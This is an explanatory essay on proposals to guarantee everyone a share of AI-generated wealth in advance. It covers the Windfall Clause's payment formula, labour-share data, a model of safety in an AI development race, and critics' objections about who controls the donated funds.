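# Advance guarantees of a universal share in AI-generated wealth

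## What it means to guarantee a share in advance, and the case for doing it early

An advance guarantee of a universal share is a commitment, made before anyone knows who will earn the wealth from artificial intelligence (AI) or how large it will be, that part of it will go to everybody. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and some people inside AI companies have proposed such guarantees because AI could make the world far richer while most of the new income goes to the people who own the machines. Supporters want the commitment made early because they expect it to be much harder to obtain once somebody is very rich. Critics usually reply that governments can tax new wealth when it arrives, as they have taxed railways and oil.

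### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) adds a stricter test, which is that machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. The difference matters because people still had jobs after the industrial revolution, but they might not in an economy that met the stricter test.

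Windfall profits are annual pre-tax profits of one company equal to about 1% or more of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) offers this threshold as a rough guide, not a fixed line. World output in 2017 was about $81 trillion, so a company would have needed some $810 billion in profit that year to reach it. Apple's 2018 profit was roughly 0.06% of GWP, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%.

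Whether a guarantee is made "in advance" depends more on what people know than on the date. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on the same proposal, calls for the commitment to be in force before any single AI firm has a serious prospect of windfall profits. A promise signed in 2030 could still qualify if nobody yet knew which firm would win the race, but one signed today by a company that privately knew it had won would not.

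A share is universal if people receive it because they are people, or citizens, and not because they worked, invested or fell into need. Proposals differ on who counts as "everyone". *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues for including everyone in the world. If building very advanced AI carries some risk of catastrophe, the paper argues, a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares that risk, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if things go well. Even a small share could be worth a lot, since if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year. Getting a small share instead of nothing would then matter much more than getting a large share instead of a small one, so the paper's priority is to guarantee everyone a minimum.

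### Four forms, and how they differ from a tax

The simplest advance guarantee is a promise to give. For example, a woman who buys a lottery ticket might sign a promise to give the village school a fifth of any winnings above a million. The Windfall Clause is a similar promise, in which an AI company agrees by contract to donate a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. The company promises money for the common good rather than a cheque to each person, and O'Keefe and colleagues think some of the money might do more good as malaria prevention than as cash.

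A sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by the state, works differently because the public owns something from the start. Norway's fund held over $1 trillion of invested oil wealth when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, and Alaska's pays residents a yearly dividend. The equivalent for AI would hold shares in AI companies.

Another option, called universal basic equity or universal basic capital, is to give every person shares of their own instead of a promise of payments. The economist John Roemer considered a similar scheme, using coupons and mutual funds, in 1994. Growiec and colleagues insist that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate the shares, because the equalising effect would otherwise collapse. There is a separate dispute over whether people do better to hold such shares individually or in a common pool.

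The last kind of guarantee is a per-capita claim on resources that nobody yet controls, which gives each person a right to an equal fraction. For example, a group of neighbours might agree, before anyone drills, that they will own any water under the common in equal parts. Advanced AI might open up very large resources, including some beyond Earth, and the proposal is to settle the division while they are still out of reach.

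The forms combine easily. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has suggested a fund that would belong to all of humanity, be financed by company pledges, and give everyone born on Earth a share.

An ordinary tax passed after the gains arrive differs from all of these. The legislature first sees who has become rich, then sets a rate over their objections, receives the money itself and decides how to use it. The next legislature can lower the rate, and citizens never hold a right to any particular fraction. An advance guarantee fixes the fraction first, and in its stronger versions gives someone outside the government a right to it. Some laws fall between the two. A parliament could pass a tax today that applied only to profits above 1% of GWP. That law would have the timing of an advance guarantee, but a simple majority could repeal it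 as soon as profits reached the threshold.

### Five questions to put to any guarantee

Much of the difference between a firm guarantee and an empty one lies in details that the word "commitment" doesn't specify. The example of the woman with the lottery ticket illustrates them.

1. Whom does the guarantee bind? She signed, but her husband did not. If he owns the ticket, or if she gives it to her brother on the night before the draw, the school may have no claim on anyone. Companies have subsidiaries, and they can sell assets.
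2. What triggers payment? Anyone can check whether a lottery win exceeded a million. A company's profit depends on accounting choices that the company makes.
3. Who may sue? The school probably can. A pupil's parents probably cannot, although the money was for their children.
4. What would a court order? It might order her to hand over the money, a remedy that lawyers call specific performance, or it might award the school damages. If the damages are smaller than the promised sum, she gains by breaking her word.
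5. Who can change the terms? She and the head teacher could agree to tear up the paper, and nobody else in the village could stop them.

### From the common good principle to time inconsistency

The modern discussion goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that developers should build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that a company could act on this principle by adopting a "windfall clause." Profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, would go to shareholders as usual, and everything above it would go to humanity at large. Since hardly any company would expect to reach the ceiling, adopting the clause should cost almost nothing.

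For some years nobody did much with the suggestion. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer and the lead author of both papers on the clause, recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but held back because of legal doubts, mainly about directors' duties to shareholders. He took up the question as an intern there in 2018. In a 2019 talk, he presented the clause as a way of serving Bostrom's principle and stressed that it should be legally binding, not just a nice gesture. People were already discussing the importance of timing by then. In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene describes the idea as a decision made "in advance, before we know who really has it".

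Bostrom attached a condition to his suggestion: the guarantee would have value only so far as people could trust the commitments. That condition is the hard part, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose a company has a chance *p* of one day owing a payment *W*. The expected cost of signing is *pW*, and less than that once the company discounts for the years in between. Signing also brings some benefit *B* straight away, such as easier recruitment or a friendlier government. A self-interested company signs if

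$$B > pW.$$

Now the windfall arrives. The chance has become a certainty, and the company has already enjoyed *B*. What it compares at this point is the payment *W* with the cost of breaking the promise, *C*, which includes damages, legal fees and lost reputation. It pays only if

$$C \geq W.$$

The first inequality does not imply the second. A company will want to make the promise and later, with the same aims, want to break it, which economists call time inconsistency. The remedy is to raise *C* beforehand or to hand over the asset so early that nothing is left to withhold. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention psychological studies in which people who commit in advance give more, partly because of loss aversion, though they acknowledge that the result may not apply to firms.

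### The argument for acting early

The case for early commitment rests on four premises: AI may shift income from labour to owners, those owners may be few, they will be able to resist sharing their gains, and people give up little by promising to share while nobody knows who will win. If all four hold, a given share is easier to secure now than later, when it would mean bargaining with a rich minority that needs nothing from everyone else.

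### Labour's share of income

Whether AI moves income away from workers depends on whether it helps them or replaces them. Growiec and colleagues put this into a simple model. Output requires physical capital *K* (machines, buildings, chips, robots) together with cognitive work *S*, and cognitive work can come from humans, *H*, or from AI:

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}.$$

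The parameter β sets the relative weight of the two inputs, but the argument depends on the exponent ω. If ω is negative, people and AI complement each other. As AI becomes abundant, human work becomes the scarce input and continues to earn a good part of income. The same is broadly true if AI takes over many tasks but a few essential ones still need a person, because labour moves to those tasks and earns well there. Labour's share of income falls towards zero only if ω lies between 0 and 1, so that AI can stand in for people in every essential task. The premise therefore depends on whether any essential task will still need a person.

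Some of the people building AI expect human labour to eventually lose its economic value. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting that the price of labour "will fall toward zero", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks people will stay useful alongside AI for a while but not in the long run. Both men lead companies that sell AI, so they may overestimate what it can do. O'Keefe warned about the Luddite fallacy, the long series of mistaken predictions that machines would end the need for work.

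*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that labour's share of US output was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. It had been 63.9% in early 2000. But the timing of the fall does not fit AI. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so well over half of the fall since 2000 happened before chatbots reached the workplace. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) makes the same point, citing the economist Gregory Daco, who holds that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI. The measure also leaves out taxes and benefits, so it shows who earns income but not who ends up with it to spend.

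The evidence on job losses is also mixed. US employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). But they attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI in October 2026, the lowest monthly figure of the year, and the AI figures rely on employers' own explanations. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, though he saw signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

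The data do not establish that AI has moved income from workers to owners. Labour's share had already fallen roughly seven points from its 2000 level before chatbots came into use at work, so it can drop that far without AI. The argument depends only on a real possibility of a further and much larger drop, which is all that O'Keefe and colleagues claim.

### How few the owners would be

It is easy to confuse a few people owning most of the shares with a few companies earning most of the profits. There are good measurements of share ownership. According to 方, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half hold 2%. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues cite 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock.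 Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated. If income moved from wages, which almost everyone has, to dividends, which few people have much of, it would become more concentrated even if a hundred AI companies divided the market.

Concentration among companies is more of a forecast. Growiec and colleagues describe a world market dominated by a handful of developers because training a leading model costs so much, but they don't measure anyone's share of revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons to expect this to continue. Serving one more customer costs a developer little, and a system that can apply lessons from one field to another favors a company with data from many fields. But they add that each industry may end up with its own specialist if skills transfer badly between fields, and that a large stock of data won't protect a company from competitors if models learn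 to manage with less. They say economists are far from agreement.

Barr also left open whether AI will become a cheap commodity with widely shared gains, as the internet did, or whether a handful of winning companies will keep most of the return. *US* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, adds that he thinks competition among AI companies has so far kept access relatively broad.

In Growiec and colleagues' model, if AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income goes to zero, and eventually so does the share earned by AI software. Software can run on any suitable hardware, so it stops being scarce. Chips and robots are then the scarce inputs, and physical capital's share of income rises towards one. Software's share may soar before it shrinks. If this is right, a guarantee written only on the profits of companies that make AI models could raise money while software's share is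 high but later miss most of the income, which would by then go to the owners of data centres and robots.

### Whether the winners could refuse

Workers have had some leverage over owners because owners needed them. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people in rich countries would lose that leverage with enough automation, because they would no longer be essential to creating wealth. Bostrom and colleagues write that automated security and surveillance could also let a regime stay in power without support from the wider elite or the public, and take a larger part of national output for itself. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a government that failed to tax the windfall beforehand would find it much harder to do so afterwards, given the money a successful firm could spend on lobbying.

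But the same report relies on the opposite expectation when it explains why companies would sign. It argues that vast private gains alongside mass unemployment could produce "immense political pressure" to tax or expropriate, and that a sensible company would rather give voluntarily. O'Keefe and colleagues address this tension in a footnote, arguing that it is hard to predict which side would win, but the fight would waste resources, so everybody gains by avoiding it. Voters do have some power for now. Reuters describes the US midterm elections of November 2026 as having swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI build-out. But that is weak evidence about a fully automated economy, in which nobody would need the voters' labor.

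A more serious difficulty is that a company strong enough to block a tax may also be strong enough to break a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that good drafting cannot rule this out, and they list ways a company could do it, from finding loopholes to bribing or threatening judges and lawmakers. The argument therefore works only if breaking a guarantee is harder than blocking a tax, and there is some reason to think it is. To block a new tax, a company only has to prevent a change in the law, and may need only one chamber of a legislature to do so. To get out of an existing contract, or to take back shares that people already hold, it needs a court or a legislature to act against identifiable people who will lose by it.

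An early guarantee is most useful when AI companies are powerful enough to resist new demands but not to escape existing obligations. If they can defy any court, the guarantee cannot be enforced, and if a legislature can still tax them at will, the guarantee adds little.

### What a promise costs today

Bostrom and colleagues borrow an idea from John Rawls, the philosopher who asked which rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. With advanced AI, some of that ignorance is real, because nobody is sure who will build it, where, or when. An extra million means less to a billionaire than to a poor family, so most people should prefer a modest certain share to a small chance of everything. A guarantee would work like insurance, which has to be bought before the outcome is known. This argument applies better to people and states than to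 companies, whose shareholders can spread their money across several rivals. For companies, the attraction has to be the low expected cost.

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of such a promise for a hypothetical firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise would cost the firm about $650 million in present value, 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

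The result depends heavily on its assumptions. With the same formula, but a 10% chance of windfall profits and payments that begin in ten years, the cost is about $170 billion, some 260 times as much. In 2019 it may have been fair to treat any one firm's chances as remote. By 2026 a handful of developers lead the field, and these companies, whose commitments matter most, are much less uncertain about their prospects. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this and called their project time-sensitive because a firm becomes less likely to sign once it has a clear prospect of windfall profits.

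Voluntary promises also have a selection problem. According to the same paper, a firm should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises, because its managers owe a duty to shareholders. The paper makes this point to reassure signatories, who might fear that signing would look like boasting. But it also means that voluntary promises will tend to come from the companies least likely ever to owe anything. A law that put shares of every AI company into a public fund would avoid this problem, but it would need a political majority and not just a willing board.

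### The main objections

The objection that governments can simply tax the gains later has good support in economics. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, once nearly all income comes from capital, a tax on capital income that the state pays out equally narrows the income gap in proportion to the rate, so a 50% tax halves it. Equal ownership of half the capital would do much the same. The effect doesn't depend on whether the law was passed early or late. O'Keefe and colleagues also grant that a tax has more democratic legitimacy than a private promise and may secure better compliance, and they would let a state tax a company that had signed the clause.

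Both replies to the model concern behaviour that it leaves out. The first is that owners who keep their capital can move it abroad, understate its value, or lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Growiec and colleagues think these temptations would be weaker if the public owned the capital, though they label this prediction speculative, and they think both policies would work better with international coordination. The second is that a state spends its tax revenue mostly on its own citizens, so people in a country without a successful AI company cannot rely on their own government to tax one for them. The case for a guarantee looks strongest to me here, because a capable legislature may need no advance promise to provide for its own people, but it has little reason to provide for anyone else.

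Competition might also remove the gains before anyone can share them. If many companies sell AI at close to cost, no windfall appears and customers benefit through low prices. The standard answer is that a promise tied to windfall profits then costs nothing and does no harm, since O'Keefe and colleagues designed it for unlikely extremes. That is fair, but it doesn't cover the case where labour's share collapses while profits are spread over dozens of companies, none of them near 1% of GWP. Prices would be low, but people without wages would have little money, and a guarantee with a high threshold would pay them nothing. Publicly or individually held shares would still pay something, provided they covered capital in general and not only a few AI developers.

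Finally, terms written early may be bad. Drafters must guess what will be scarce, and the prediction that income will pass from software to hardware shows how easily they could pick the wrong target. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a disadvantage in deciding without knowledge of later conditions. Bostrom and colleagues warn that existing agreements might weaken during very rapid change. On the other hand, people negotiate more fairly while circumstances are calm than when some are much richer and others resentful, and drafters can tie payments to the size of the world economy so that growth does not make them trivial.

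Drafters can also leave room for revision. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest an independent global body that would judge, at a company's request, whether a well-designed tax should replace part of the company's obligation under the clause. Such a body could correct an early mistake, but a company with a trillion dollars at stake would quickly send lawyers to argue for reducing what it owes.

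## How the Windfall Clause works and why a company might sign it

A Windfall Clause is an agreement between the AI company that makes the promise (the signatory) and a body that receives the money and passes it on (the distributor). O'Keefe and colleagues leave many of its terms open but work through one payment formula in detail as a proof of concept.

### The payment formula

The formula works like an income tax with brackets. Each year the signatory expresses its pre-tax profits as a percentage of GWP and pays a rising rate on successive slices. It pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If *x* is the profit and *D* the payment, both as percentages of GWP, then

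$$D(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le 0.1\\ 0.01\,(x-0.1) & 0.1<x\le 1\\ 0.009+0.2\,(x-1) & 1<x\le 10\\ 1.809+0.5\,(x-10) & x>10\end{cases}$$

A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product (GWP) would owe 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of its profits. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP (0.009% of GWP), and 20% of profits between 1% and 2% of GWP (0.2% of GWP).

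The other example in the report is set in 2060 and uses an OECD forecast of $268 trillion for GWP, in 2010 dollars. A company earns $5 trillion from AI that year. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, more than all Americans together gave to charity in 2018.

Each higher rate applies only to profits above its threshold, so the bill doesn't jump when a company crosses one. Suppose instead that a company owed nothing on profits below 1% of GWP, but 20% of its entire profits once they passed that level. With the world economy at its 2026 size, a company whose profits rose from 0.99% to 1.01% of GWP would earn an extra $25 billion and owe $255 billion, which would give it a strong incentive to keep its profits down. Under the brackets, the same rise adds less than $3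 billion to the bill, and the signatory always keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax.

Payments start at a rate of 1% because this costs a signatory little and lets the company get used to paying and the distributor get used to spending. A typical Fortune 500 company already gives about that share of its pre-tax earnings to charity. Starting small also lets the two argue about who should benefit while the sums are still modest, and a company that has paid for years will find it harder to claim that it never meant to be bound. The 20% rate is slightly below the US corporate tax rate of 21%, so a company in that bracket faces something like a second corporate tax on its additional profits. O’Keefe and colleagues find it difficult to imagine any company reaching the top bracket, which would require sales equal to half of world output at a profit margin of 20%.

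A drawback of rising rates is that the same total profit yields much less when it is split among companies or spread over several years. One company earning 9% of GWP would owe about 1.6% of GWP, while ten companies earning 0.9% each would together owe 0.08%, a twentieth as much. A company that earned 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next would owe 0.209%, but if it earned 1% in each year it would owe 0.018% in total.

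### The thresholds in 2026

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, in its April 2026 edition, puts world output at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. On the 2026 figure, the formula gives these payments:

| Profits as a share of GWP | Profits in dollars | Annual payment | Payment as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $126 billion | nothing | 0% |
| 0.5% | $631 billion | $5 billion | 0.8% |
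| 1% | $1.26 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.53 trillion | $264 billion | 10.5% |
| 5% | $6.31 trillion | $1.02 trillion | 16.2% |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion | $2.28 trillion | 18.1% |

These sums would transform the budgets of global health programmes, but they would provide only a small universal income. If the distributor shared $264 billion equally among roughly eight billion people, each would get $33 a year. Even if the world economy grew fiftyfold and the company still earned 2% of it, each person would get about $1,650, far below the $40,000 that Bostrom and colleagues had in mind. To support people who can no longer earn a living, the clause would need much higher rates or several companies paying at once.

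In 2018 the only company above the first threshold was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Its after-tax profit of about $111 billion was 0.129% of GWP, and on that figure the formula would have cost it some $250 million. The clause counts profit before tax, so the real bill would have been higher. The first threshold has since risen from $86 billion to $126 billion. A company that made $150 billion before tax in 2026 would owe only about $240 million, or 0.16% of its profit. The bill becomes serious only above the 1% threshold, which is more than eleven times Aramco's 2018 profit.

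The contract would also have to specify whether GWP is measured at market exchange rates, as in the figures above, or at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. The IMF projects world output of $222.8 trillion for 2026 at purchasing power parity, so the company with $2.53 trillion in profits would owe about $80 billion instead of $264 billion. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest naming an official source such as the World Bank, but that alone would not settle which measure applies.

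A bigger gap is that the clause applies only to profits. A laboratory that spends all its income on salaries, research and rented computing power reports no profit and owes nothing, however large its sales. (Chips that it buys reduce profit more slowly, because accountants spread their cost over several years.) Fast-growing companies often reinvest everything they earn, so a laboratory could do this without trying to avoid the clause. The laboratory's shareholders can still become extremely rich, because the value of their shares reflects the profits that investors expect later. The clause might therefore pay nothing during the years when AI is changing the economy fastest and people most need help.

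### Other ways to write the clause

One remedy is to base payments on a company's market value instead of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this especially promising, because managers can't easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. But a company might owe billions in a year when it made no profit, and it would have to borrow the money or sell assets.

A company without cash can still pay in shares. Suppose it has 900 million shares and, on reaching the threshold, creates another 100 million for the distributor. The distributor then owns a tenth of the company and receives a tenth of every future dividend. The existing shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares now represents a smaller part of the company. The company could also give the distributor contingent convertible bonds at the start, which are loans that would turn into shares if it made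 windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend non-voting shares, which would give the public no say over the AI, because a transfer of control would raise further legal problems.

A cap on returns is a contractual limit on the total each share can pay an investor. Anything above the limit goes to the distributor, as in the cap that OpenAI adopted in 2019. This addresses the problem of a few people becoming enormously rich more directly, but shareholders who have reached the limit can gain nothing more from the company's success.

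O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that a company more likely to earn a windfall might promise less. For two companies to bear the same expected cost, one that is ten times as likely to earn a windfall would promise a tenth as much. That might persuade a leading developer to sign, but it would also mean that the company most likely to owe money had promised the least.

Jason Valenti, a product manager who describes himself as "not an economist", has proposed a version with two layers. The upper layer applies to profits above 0.25% of GWP, and its rate rises to 25% on profits above 1% of GWP. Valenti puts the starting point at about $275 billion a year, though on the IMF's projection for 2026 it would be $316 billion. The lower layer is a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. Laboratories would owe this fee even if they reinvested their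 earnings and reported no profit. However, Valenti estimates that in its first decade the fee would raise only low billions of dollars and pay no dividends.

### What the company gets in return

All these versions work only if there is a company for which the benefit of signing, *B*, exceeds the expected cost, *pW*. The argument that directors may lawfully sign relies on the same comparison, because a promise with a low expected cost can be good business.

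Customers and employees may prefer a company that has promised to share. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the protests at Google and Microsoft over controversial uses of AI as a sign that top researchers care what their employer does. They also cite a finding by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. This is a correlation, and firms with good reputations may differ in other ways that make people accept lower wages.

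As a rough illustration, suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 specialists at $500,000 each, the upper end of the usual range at top firms in 2018. If signing lets it pay them 5% less, it saves $25 million a year, which has a present value of $250 million at a discount rate of 10%. That would cover more than a third of the $650 million that the promise costs a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but less than 0.2% of the $170 billion that it costs a company with a 10% chance of one in ten years.

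A leading company would need a larger benefit to sign, and the most plausible one is protection from heavy taxes and expropriation. O'Keefe and colleagues think this protection could be strongest abroad, where a company has less political support and where other countries expecting a share might object if one government took everything.

"The Windfall Clause" gives the historical example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo. It made such large profits from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The company clearly thought that giving some money away could protect the rest. But it made the offer after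 the windfall and chose the amount itself, so the example is weak evidence that a company would bind itself beforehand.

The benefits of signing come before any large payment, so a company that discounts the future may gain even if the payment is as large as the benefits. But the benefits last only while people believe the company will keep its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that signing might make managers feel entitled to behave worse in other ways, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

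### A model of the race

Companies might also sign because they fear a disaster. If several are racing to build transformative AI, each may neglect safety to stay ahead, and all might prefer a race with less at stake. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines this possibility by adding a windfall clause to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

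In the model, each company has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so a company's score is *c* − *s*, and the company with the highest score wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. Bova and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it measures how much companies mind losing to a rival. At 0 they don't mind, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad for them as a disaster.

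Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. By staying behind it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stays behind as long as

$$s-\Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

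The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up behind. This level equals the leader's head start divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), or full safety if the head start is at least as large as enmity. With a head start of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Now the companies sign a clause under which the winner gives away a fraction *τ* of its prize. The donation may still be worth something to the winner, who might care about malaria too. Let *d* stand for what Bova and colleagues call donation enmity. At *d* = 0 a company values a donation as much as money in its own hands, and at *d* = 1 it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. The winner now gets 1 − *τd*, and a loser gets (1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *d*). Winning and losing have become more alike, and the companies behave as if enmity had fallen to

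$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

If they pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, even though it gives half the prize away, because it is much more likely to get a prize. The runner-up's expected payoff also rises, from 0.2 to 0.47.

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each company compares everyone being bound with no one being bound. Their standard case has two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5. If the companies decide before they know who is ahead, both gain by pledging the entire prize, as long as *d* is at most about 0.4. Neither then has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster falls from about 23% to zero. Companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous,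 for example if there are more competitors or if they are closer in capability. Bova and colleagues sensibly advise policymakers not to make the race more dangerous to get companies to sign.

A company may also sign late, once everyone knows who is ahead. It can then choose a pledge just large enough to make full safety worthwhile. In the example with a head start of 0.2, that pledge is about 65% of the prize, and the leader's expected payoff rises to 0.87. Bova and colleagues find that some late clause benefits everybody whenever *d* is 0.5 or less, unless the leader is so far ahead that it can be fully safe without one.

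From this they conclude that companies would rarely want to leave an early clause when they learned their positions. But in the standard case, their formulas give a different answer for the leader. A leader that has pledged everything expects 1 − *d*, which is 0.8 if *d* is 0.2. Without the clause it expects Δ/*e*, which is higher whenever its head start is more than 0.4. If two companies' capabilities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, that happens 64% of the time. The leader would then prefer no clause, while the runner-up would want to keep it. This is the time inconsistency described earlier, and the clause lasts only if the leader cannot withdraw.

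The results also depend on the size of the pledge. They are most encouraging when the company gives away everything, but the illustrative formula takes about 10% from a company whose profits equal 2% of GWP. In the numerical example, a 10% pledge raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. The rate rises with profits, but the formula always takes less than half of the total.

The model assumes that there is a single winner, that a disaster would hurt every company equally, that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and that the winner pays what it promised. Bova and colleagues suggest further work on cases with several winners, repeated negotiation, or competitors other than companies. The prize in their model can include market share or economic power, but the clause as O'Keefe and colleagues wrote it shares only money, so companies racing for control of the technology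 would still have most of their reason to race.

### Who would spend the money

The model also treats a donation as equally attractive to the winner and the losers. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the pseudonymous critic Larks (2023) argues that this is the proposal's mistake, because in practice the winning company's chief executive would decide where the money went. In an ordinary company, profits belong to shareholders, including pension funds and millions of small investors, and a board watches how the chief executive spends them. A clause would take a large part of those profits from the shareholders and give it to management to spend on "the benefit of humanity", a phrase broad enough to cover most political causes.

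Ben West illustrated the argument with numbers in a reply to Larks, who agreed with the summary. A founder who owns 10% of a company controls 10% of its profits. If a clause takes half the profits, the founder's own share drops to 5%, but the founder also directs the 50% taken by the clause to causes of their choice. Many founders might prefer that. Losing would be worse for their rivals than it would be without the clause, because the winner would have a vast political fund and the rivals' investments in the winning company would pay less.

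The model can account for this objection. Suppose again that companies pledge half the prize, but the winner values the donations fully (*d* = 0) while the losers dislike them more than they dislike the rival's ordinary profits (*d* = 0.7, with *e* still at 0.5). A loser now gets 0.4 where the winner gets 1, so enmity rises to 0.6 and the leader's safety drops from 0.4 to 0.33. The same clause made the race safer in the earlier example, and the result differs here only because of who likes the causes.

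The best reply is that a properly written clause would not give the chief executive this power. O'Keefe and colleagues would send the money to a separate distributor, and suggest legal duties, outside review and elected decision-makers to hold it accountable. West made much the same point, noting that their sketches use trusts the developer does not control, such as the Windfall Trust. Larks answered that the criticism was aimed at the clause as companies would probably implement it. Larks knew of no company that had set up a binding trust, and expected management to have great influence over the make-up of any future trust. Larks also doubted that board oversight would help much, since technology founders often hold extra votes or fill their boards with friends.

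O'Keefe and colleagues give some support to this worry. They suggest winning companies over by giving them some influence over how the distributor spends the money. That influence makes signing more attractive, but it also makes the winner's donations appeal more to the winner and less to everyone else, and this combination speeds up the race.

Larks would fix the beneficiaries in advance. If every company had to pay the same people, it would matter less which company won. The candidates include the US government, the United Nations and an equal payment to every person on Earth, which Larks says should be made in cash rather than spent on people's behalf. Larks thinks none of them is ideal and that paying everyone could be hard. Even so, the objection gives a new reason to make the share universal, because with equal cash payments the winner can't choose who gets the money, and a rival who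 loses the race still receives the same as everyone else.

### Whether investors would go elsewhere

Investors might prefer companies that haven't signed. If so, the clause would put more public-spirited developers at a disadvantage and make a less scrupulous company more likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues write that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

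How much the clause would handicap a company depends on how much of its value comes from the chance of windfall profits. Suppose two otherwise identical companies are each worth $100 billion, $20 billion of which comes from that chance. If one signs a clause that would take a fifth of the windfall, its value falls to $96 billion. To raise $10 billion, it must sell 10.4% of itself while its rival sells 10%, which is a nuisance but hardly fatal. If $80 billion of the value comes from the chance of a windfall, the signatory is worth $84 billion and must sell 11.9%. O'Keefe and colleagues expect windfalls to make up very little of a company's present value. This is reasonable for a diversified technology company, but much less so for a laboratory whose investors are betting on transformative AI.

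The proposed solution is to pay the distributor in shares and let the company raise new money by issuing preferred shares, which would have a better claim to the windfall. If "preferred" only means being paid first when money is short, it gives investors little, because a company that is short of money has no windfall to share. If it means that the new shares are exempt from the clause, investors would be satisfied, but the promise would shrink with every round of fundraising. If a company signed with 100 shares and later issued 300 exempt ones, the clause would apply to only a quarter of its profits.

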